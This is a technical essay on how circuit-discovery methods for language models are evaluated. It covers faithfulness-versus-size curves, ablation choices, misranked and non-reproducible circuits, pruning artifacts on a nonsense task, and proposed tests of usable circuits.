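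In HuBERT, a speech encoder, the gap between training and test scores was larger on a harder task. The circuit for telling voiced from unvoiced consonants scored 98.1% on training data and 96.9% on test data. The circuit for identifying which of 24 consonants was spoken scored 84.5% on training data and 79.4% on test data. A knee measured on training data is therefore probably least reliable on hard tasks.

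*CircuitKIT* (2026), a software toolkit for circuit research, builds both checks into its standard protocol. By default it finds a circuit on 256 examples and scores it on 256 others. It then repeats the search on three resampled datasets and reports how much the circuits overlap. The overlap doesn't show where the knee is, but scoring the same three circuits at each size could put error bars on the curve.

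### What moves the whole curve

Harder tasks generally need larger circuits. In HuBERT, Wei and colleagues' circuits kept 0.8% of the edges for the two-way voicing task, 3.3% for 15 vowels and 7% for 24 consonants. Test accuracy fell from 96.9% to 89.2% and 79.4% on these tasks, so the circuits would probably differ more in size at equal accuracy. The shares also rose in Wav2Vec 2.0, but only from 0.3% to 0.6% and 0.9%, so a knee found in one model would be a poor guide to the knee in the other.

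Varying the prompts within one task has a similar effect. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) compares variants of indirect object identification in GPT-2 at a single size, 5% of the edges. It scores each circuit found by edge attribution patching on the variant it came from. Faithfulness was 0.07 on the ordinary two-person prompts and −0.85 on prompts with three people. If 1 stands for the full model, as it usually does, both circuits are far from the flat part of their curves. The paper also plots faithfulness over a range of sizes for each combination of task and model, and these curves are a much better basis for comparing the variants.

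The curve also depends on whether size is counted in edges or nodes. Yu and colleagues' edge-only circuits for indirect objects and for factual questions kept 2.97% and 3.15% of the model's edges, but used 19% and 84% of its nodes. The two tasks look about equally demanding when plotted against edges, but the factual circuit is more than four times as large when plotted against nodes, presumably because its edges are spread thinly over most of the model.

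The number of edges on the axis may differ from the number tested. Many studies run a circuit by keeping all the outgoing edges of every component in it. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* calls this source-level evaluation and finds that it raises a circuit's accuracy by up to 85 percentage points compared with keeping only the selected edges. In GPT-2 Small, selecting a single edge from a first-layer head would also keep the head's other 408 edges. A curve that plots selected edges but scores source-level circuits will therefore bend much too far to the left.

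The unit also changes when edges are counted separately at each token position. Most methods include an edge at every position in the prompt or at none, so if a task uses an edge only at the last of 12 tokens, the circuit still has to include it at all 12. *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (Haklay, Orgad et al., 2025) scores each edge separately at each position and adds edges that connect one position to another. On Greater-Than in GPT-2 Small, its circuits match the faithfulness of circuits that ignore position, with orders of magnitude fewer edges.

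Some of that gain comes only from counting edges more finely, but some comes from better scores. An edge can help at one position and hurt at another, so adding up the two effects makes it look unimportant. When Haklay and colleagues ranked edges with and without this cancellation, 17% of the top 1% of edges changed. Two rankings from different subsets of the data differed by only 4%.

To match positions across prompts of different lengths, Haklay and colleagues divide each prompt into labelled spans, such as the subject or the start year. The choice of spans affects the curve. One set of spans, written by a language model, kept all four digits of the start year together, while the human version split them into two pairs. The circuits with the undivided year were less faithful at small sizes and caught up only at larger ones. The task depends on the last two digits, so a circuit that can't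 separate them from the first two has to include edges for both pairs.

The choice of ablation can move the curve most of all. Yu and colleagues argue that replacing activations with values from an altered prompt is too lenient because the "removed" edges still pass on much of the task's information, so they prefer to set them to zero. For indirect objects, edge activations on the original and altered prompts had an average cosine similarity of 0.996 (1 means they point in the same direction), compared with 0.597 for an unrelated sentence. With zero ablation, an ACDC circuit with 2.45% of the edges scored 51.6%, about the same as guessing between the two names, while their own edge-only circuit with 2.97% scored 100%.

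The comparison favours DiscoGP, which trained under zero ablation, while ACDC chose its edges by swapping in activations from altered prompts. The similarity figures are also weaker evidence than they look, because two prompts that differ only in their names should produce nearly identical activations, and the 0.4% that differs may be the part that identifies the right name. Zero ablation also makes the circuit rebuild everything the shared sentence would otherwise supply, which should push the knee towards larger circuits. Yu and colleagues still found that accuracy held down to about 1% of the edges. Either the circuit needs few edges to rebuild the shared sentence on this task, or accuracy is too coarse to show what it fails to rebuild. A KL curve over the full vocabulary for the same circuits would help to tell which.

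## Whether a better curve means a better circuit

Most work on circuit masks treats a lower curve as progress. If one method reaches a KL of 0.2 with 400 edges and another needs 1,000, the smaller circuit excludes more of the model and leaves less to interpret. Bhaskar and colleagues argue for Edge Pruning largely on these grounds, and the MIB benchmark's area scores are based on the same idea. Curves are also useful because anyone can recompute them, while researchers may never agree on which circuit is the "real" one.

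The case against inferring a better circuit from a better curve is that a search for small, faithful circuits returns any set of edges that passes the test, for whatever reason. There are about 2 to the power 3,700 ways to choose 500 of GPT-2 Small's 32,491 edges, while 200 prompts with two possible answers each allow only 2 to the power 200 patterns of answers. On average, about 2 to the power 3,500 circuits share each pattern. Circuits aren't spread evenly over the patterns, but the count shows why passing a test on 200 prompts is weak evidence by itself of how a circuit works. Matching the full model's probabilities over the whole vocabulary is a much stricter requirement, though it still covers only those prompts.

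### A circuit for a nonsense task

An independent study has replicated Gao and colleagues' finding that weight-sparse models have smaller circuits than dense ones. The replicator trained similar models on simple stories and pruned them for three tasks: choosing "he" or "she" to match a name, a simplified version of indirect object identification that ends in "him" or "her", and ending a sentence with a full stop or a question mark. The sparse models had smaller circuits than the dense one on both pronoun tasks. On the punctuation task, only two of the sparse models did, and by a smaller margin.

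The replicator then invented a task that the model had no reason to learn, in which the right answer was "is" after a male name and "when" after a female name. Pruning found a circuit of about 30 nodes with a loss below 0.05, which means an average probability above 95% on the right answer. The ordinary pronoun task needs about ten nodes for a similar loss. That difference is somewhat reassuring, but 30 nodes is still very few for a skill that the model presumably lacks.

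The result depends partly on the loss, because Gao and colleagues' method trains the mask to do the task rather than to match the full model. The full model surely gives "is" little probability in that position, so a KL loss would penalise the nonsense circuit heavily. Masks trained on KL are therefore less exposed to this problem.

One commenter on the replication, who had seen similar results when pruning other language-model graphs, explained how such circuits can arise. In a large graph, many nodes have strong effects that cancel out. A mask can remove some of these nodes and keep the ones they cancelled. Suppose four nodes affect the choice between "is" and "when" after a male name, adding +3, +1, −2 and −2 to the logit difference. The total is 0, so the full model has no preference. A mask that keeps the two positive nodes and zeroes the others gives a difference of 4.

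The commenter's remedy is to ablate a random or adversarially chosen part of what lies outside the circuit, instead of ablating all of it at once. The losses for the four nodes are as follows.

| What happens to the two excluded nodes | Logit difference | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Both always off | 4 | 0.02 |
| Each on or off at random | 4, 2, 2 or 0 | 0.24 on average |
| An adversary picks the worst case | 0 | 0.69 |

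At Gao and colleagues' target loss of 0.15, the circuit passes only if both nodes are always off. An unrestricted adversary is too harsh, because it can break even a good circuit by exploiting random noise in individual prompts. The commenter's group therefore makes the adversary choose one ablation scheme for a whole batch. The group uses this method to split a model's weights into simpler parts, so its value for circuit masks is still a conjecture. Hadad and colleagues' certified test is a strict version of the same idea, but it takes so much computation that it has been used only on tiny networks.

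In the replication, zero ablation usually gave smaller circuits than mean ablation at the same loss, so the replicator switched to it early. In hindsight, the replicator thinks mean ablation may have given more faithful circuits, though the circuit for matching a pronoun to a name would have been about 100 nodes larger.

The other choice concerns layer normalisation, which rescales activations to a standard size. A pruned model adds less to the residual stream, so the final rescaling multiplies what is left by a larger factor. A useful signal of size 1 comes out as 0.1 in a stream of size 10, but as 0.5 in a pruned stream of size 2. A few nodes can therefore produce a confident answer that they could not produce in the full model. When the replicator froze the scaling factors at their values in the full model, circuits at the same loss became much larger. Zero ablation and unfrozen scaling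 would have looked like the better settings if judged by the curve alone.

### Readable circuits that describe a different model

The pruned circuits looked interpretable, and the replicator could explain how they worked. The explanations often failed in the original model.

In the full model, one attention head attends from the last token to the name, as expected when the task is to match a pronoun. In the pruned pronoun circuit, the same head spreads its attention evenly over all tokens, because the mask removed everything that computes where it attends. The circuit still works without this step because the only signals it kept are strong on names and close to zero elsewhere.

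Individual nodes also change meaning between the pruned and original models. One node in the simplified indirect-object circuit is negative on female names in the pruned model and positive on male names in the original. In the punctuation circuit, one node separates questions from statements in the pruned model, but in the original, its value at the end of a sentence doesn't predict whether the sentence is a question.

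The clearest failure came from repeating the same pruning run. The simplified indirect-object prompts have the form "when Mia was at the store, Leo urged", where the right answer is "her". The two people had opposite genders in every training prompt, so matching the pronoun to the person named first gave the same answers as choosing the pronoun that doesn't fit the person named second. When both people have the same gender, the second rule always gives the wrong answer.

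The full model gives the right pronoun an average probability of 0.89 on opposite-gender prompts and 0.81 on same-gender prompts, so it must mostly rely on the first name. The replicator ran pruning 100 times with different starting values and data orders, and 77 runs reached a loss below 0.15. Many of those 77 circuits gave the right pronoun a probability near zero on same-gender prompts, even though all 77 would score well on a trade-off curve measured on the training prompts.

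A KL loss alone wouldn't prevent this, since the two rules agree on every training prompt. Freezing the scaling factors led to better behaviour on same-gender prompts in a large model and worse behaviour in a smaller one, which the replicator found surprising. All 100 runs used the same tuned settings, so some of this may be due to luck in the choice of settings.

As the replicator says, the results are stronger evidence against the pruning method than against weight-sparse training. We don't yet know whether sparse models still have smaller circuits than dense models when the pruning method has to find faithful circuits.

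### How much the measurement moves the score

The type of ablation is only one of the choices that move a fixed circuit's faithfulness score. Miller and colleagues compared seven earlier circuit studies and found that no two measured faithfulness in the same way. They then changed one choice at a time for Wang and colleagues' indirect-object circuit:

- Ablating edges instead of whole components raised the score substantially.
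- Replacing activations with those from another prompt, instead of the mean, lowered it.
- Ablating at every token position, instead of only outside the positions the circuit specifies, lowered it.
- Using more prompts to compute the mean raised it.

The result also depends on whether the averaging is done before or after taking percentages. Suppose the full model's logit difference is 4 on one prompt and 0.5 on another, and the circuit's is 3 and 1.5. Averaging the logit differences first gives 2.25 for both the model and the circuit, or 100%. Taking the percentage for each prompt first gives 75% and 300%, which average 188%. Neither figure shows that the circuit is off by 1 on both prompts.

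The choice of ablation can greatly change a circuit's score. In one task, Pythia-2.8B must recall whether an athlete plays football, baseball or basketball, so guessing gives 33% accuracy. The published circuit scores 0% when the replacement activations come from an athlete in a different sport, because those activations carry a wrong answer. It scores far higher under mean ablation, so a curve for this task would look very different under the two ablations. The low score doesn't refute the researchers who found the circuit, because they wanted to locate where the model recalls the fact.

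### Worse circuits with better scores

A score shift that was the same for every circuit would not affect comparisons between circuits. In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether the ranking holds up by comparing pairs of equal-sized circuits for the same task, so that neither had an advantage on the curve's horizontal axis.

For each circuit S they computed two numbers. F(S) is the negative KL divergence on 100 validation prompts. Q(S) is the share of 100 other prompts on which the circuit gives the same answer as the full model, using activations from other prompts as replacements. (For Greater-Than, Q is the share of correct answers.) A pair is misranked when

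Q(B) > Q(W) but F(W) > F(B)

so that a researcher who follows F picks W, the circuit that behaves less like the model.

The first circuits were made by swapping randomly chosen parts of known circuits for parts outside them, so no search algorithm could have caused any misranking. On four tasks in pretrained models, this gave 50,535 pairs. With replacement activations from other prompts, F misranked 2,879 pairs (5.7%), and the loss in Q was five points or more in 333 pairs (under 1%). With zero ablation, F misranked 32% of pairs, and the loss in Q was at least five points in 21% of all pairs. On Greater-Than, F with zero ablation misranked 53% of pairs, about the same as random guessing.

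Next they ran four discovery methods with 30 seeds each and compared circuits found by the same method. The table covers the four pretrained-model tasks. "Points lost" is the average drop in Q among the misranked pairs.

| Method | Misranked, other prompts | Points lost | Misranked, zero ablation | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edge attribution patching | 15.9% | 1.82 | 44.1% | 4.07 |
| EAP-IG | 24.4% | 1.10 | 37.6% | 1.44 |
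| ACDC | 20.6% | 0.87 | 39.9% | 1.40 |
| Trained edge mask | 13.2% | 1.96 | 42.9% | 11.75 |

The 11.75 points are the most alarming figure, and they come from trained masks. But F there uses zero ablation while Q uses activations from other prompts, so much of the disagreement is the sensitivity to ablation that Miller and colleagues had already described. A researcher who thinks zero ablation is the right test could say that choosing by Q gives the wrong circuit. The masks also had at most 300 training updates, a tenth of what Edge Pruning uses on GPT-2 Small. On acronym completion, they matched the model's answers only 33% of the time, compared with 88% for the hand-found circuit. Choosing from a pool that mixes good and badly trained masks can produce large losses.

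In the columns where both numbers come from other prompts, the losses are one or two points. Each Q is computed from 100 prompts, and at 95% agreement its standard error is about two points. Comparing circuits on the same prompts reduces the noise, but many of these misrankings could still reverse on a new sample. There is therefore strong evidence that a curve under one ablation can mislead about behaviour under another, but weaker evidence that it misleads much when the ablation stays the same.

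KL, logit difference and probability difference all favoured the worse circuit in 1,354 of 15,948 comparisons between discovered circuits (about 8%), so switching among these metrics doesn't help in those cases.

Geng and colleagues think the cause is the altered context in which a circuit runs. The parts it keeps receive replaced signals as well as real ones, and the replacements affect some circuits less than others. To test this, they took 100 misranked pairs and restored the full model's real signals on some of the excluded edges. In 96 pairs, some choice of edges reversed the ranking on both validation and held-out prompts. In 60 pairs, restoring signals at about 5% of the places where they enter was enough. They tried up to 50 random choices per pair, so the result shows that context can cause a misranking, but not how often it does. The restored signals may also carry information that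 the circuit could not compute itself, so the paper offers the method as a diagnostic, not a new score.

### Several circuits for one task

A curve can misrank two circuits only if one is better than the other, but some tasks have many good circuits with little in common. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* finds such circuits by training masks with Yu and colleagues' DiscoGP method and penalizing edges that an earlier circuit uses. For indirect object identification in GPT-2 Small, two circuits of 1,158 and 1,289 edges both score 100% under zero ablation. They share 96 edges, or 4.1% of their combined edges, while two random circuits of these sizes would share about 46.

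Repeating the search 20 times gives circuits that average 929 edges and 99.6% accuracy, but only 11 edges appear in all 20. Without the penalty, runs that differ only in their starting values have 20 edges in common. ACDC's circuits also change when it visits the attention heads in a different order, although the numbering of heads within a layer is arbitrary. At one fixed threshold, its circuits averaged 353 edges, and 174 edges appeared in all of them.

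The paper's explanation is that if the answer depends on the sum of contributions from many edges, there are far more subsets of edges than distinguishable totals. With 40 edges, there are 138 billion ways to choose 20. If the totals lie between −10 and 10 and differences below 0.01 don't matter, about 69 million subsets share each total on average. When the model prefers the right answer by a wide margin, all subsets near the same total give the same answer. The argument assumes that contributions add up, which is only approximately true in a transformer.

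*All Circuits Lead to Rome* concludes that the alternative circuits are all present and active when the model runs normally. One of its results makes this doubtful. Removing the 1,158-edge circuit from the full model leaves over 31,000 edges, including 1,193 of the other circuit's 1,289, yet accuracy falls to 46%. The other circuit alone scores 100%. Either it depends heavily on the 96 shared edges, or it works only when the rest of the network is off. In the second case, its accuracy may come from removing edges that normally cancel its effect, as in the nonsense task.

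Its smallest circuit raises the same doubt. Three edges carry the token vectors through the first MLP into the value input of head 7 in layer 10, and from there to the output. This circuit alone picks the right name on 86.7% of prompts. No edges reach the head's query or key inputs, so it must attend evenly to all tokens. Wang and colleagues had found that this head lowers the score of names it attends to. Since the wrong name appears twice in each prompt and the right one once, attending evenly would lower the wrong name's score more. This would explain the accuracy as a shortcut that has little to do with how the full model finds the name.

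The paper also ran Edge Pruning with different seeds under two losses, and the choice of loss made a large difference to how much the circuits overlapped. Overlap here is the share of their combined edges that two circuits have in common, measured for the pair that shares the least.

| Task | Loss | Average edges | Accuracy | Smallest overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | Task loss | 320 | 98.7% | 6% |
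| Indirect object | KL to the full model | 499 | 97.0% | 34% |
| Docstring | Task loss | 1,749 | 99.8% | 11% |
| Docstring | KL to the full model | 3,428 | 88.3% | 34% |

In both comparisons, the task loss gives smaller and more accurate circuits, so it looks better on a plot of accuracy against size, but its circuits are far less reproducible. The 50–70% overlap between seeds that Bhaskar and colleagues report came from the KL loss, and it is a typical value, whereas the table gives the overlap for the worst pair. Matching the whole output distribution, as the KL loss does, probably rules out many circuits that happen to get the answer right, which is a good reason to accept a somewhat worse accuracy curve. Some disagreement between seeds remains even with the KL loss.

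### Four tests of a usable circuit

If the curve can't show whether a circuit is good, other tests are needed. A circuit can reasonably be called usable if it behaves like the model on new prompts, a fresh sample of data yields much the same circuit, changing its parts in the intact model has the predicted effect, and a person can read it and give an explanation that holds up when checked. *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Seth, Gosalia and colleagues, 2026) describes CircuitKIT, which automates versions of all of these except the reading by a person.

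New prompts should include a kind not used in training, since held-out prompts of the same kind would not have caught the same-gender failures. CircuitKIT can score a circuit on paraphrases and on a related task, such as indirect objects in two-sentence contexts, and it reports scores under more than one ablation. For EAP-IG circuits in six model families and two tasks, all 12 scores were at least 0.91 when the excluded edges carried activations from an altered prompt, but they ranged from 0.24 to 1.00 when everything outside the circuit was set to zero. A circuit for refusing harmful requests recovered 85% of the model's behaviour with altered-prompt activations, but leaned towards complying when the rest of the model was off.

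CircuitKIT's circuits from different data samples overlapped by 0.80 to 0.92 in the same 12 cases. Those figures are high partly because the circuits are large. At the setting Seth and colleagues used, a circuit keeps about 70% of the components (371 of 528 in Llama-3.2-1B), and two random selections of that size would overlap by 0.54. These results are weak evidence about the stability of circuits that keep 1% of the edges, where chance overlap is close to zero and seeds matter more.

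Interventions give the most discouraging results. Seth and colleagues removed 30% of Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, chosen by different importance rankings, and measured accuracy on yes/no reading questions. The model kept 98.6% of its original accuracy with the ranking from Bian and colleagues' IBCircuit, but only 57.1% with EAP-IG's, not much more than the 51.9% from random removal. Across ten rankings, those with higher faithfulness under altered-prompt activations tended to keep less accuracy, with a rank correlation of −0.78. When Seth and colleagues instead stored less important parts of the model at lower precision, faithfulness under zero ablation predicted the accuracy kept (0.73), but faithfulness under altered-prompt activations didn't. Retraining only the 30% of parameters that a circuit marked as important worked no better on average than retraining a random 30%.

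These are single-seed runs, and the pruning result covers one model and one task. The runs also test compression more than explanation, since a model may need parts that keep its activations in a normal range but do nothing specific to the task. A closer test of explanation would change a part in the intact model and check whether the output changes as expected from that part's role in the circuit.

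Readability is the hardest to automate, and the replication shows why it isn't enough on its own. Its circuits were readable, but the nodes' roles in the pruned model often didn't match their behaviour in the original. In a better test, a person writes down what each part does after looking only at the circuit, and someone then checks those claims against activations in the full model. The evenly spread attention head would fail this test. The test is slow, so researchers could apply it to at most one or two circuits from a sweep.

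### What a sweep can add

A sweep can give evidence about these tests that a single circuit can't. If an edge stays in the circuit when the target changes from 400 edges to 300 and then to 200, it probably isn't an artifact of the chosen target. Edges that appear at some targets but not others may be interchangeable with other edges.

The persistence of edges across circuit sizes is informative only if each mask comes from its own training run, because circuits made by re-thresholding one mask are always nested. Retrained masks also need a baseline for the differences between seeds. Bhaskar and colleagues' circuits of equal size share 50–70% of their combined edges, so each contains 67–82% of the other's edges. If 75% of a 300-edge circuit's edges reappear at 400 edges, that is within this range. The change of target has then had no detectable effect, and the missing quarter may be due to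 the seed.

For latents, the nearly nested masks on Gemma 9B are one measurement of this kind. For edges, the nearest evidence comes from repeated runs at the same setting. With only the 11 edges common to all 20 circuits in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, the model still picked the right name on over 90% of prompts under zero ablation. Edges that persist across runs can therefore account for much of the performance. But the three-edge circuit that likely relies on a shortcut is drawn from those same 11 edges, so persistence doesn't show that edges play the same role in the full model as in the circuit.

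Training Edge Pruning at three neighbouring targets with five seeds each would measure edge persistence on one task. On GPT-2 Small, the 15 runs would take about 45 minutes each, or roughly 11 GPU-hours in total. Scoring all 15 circuits on a kind of prompt left out of training, such as same-gender pairs, would take almost no extra compute and would show whether circuits of a certain size consistently follow the model's rule or whether that varies with the seed at every size.
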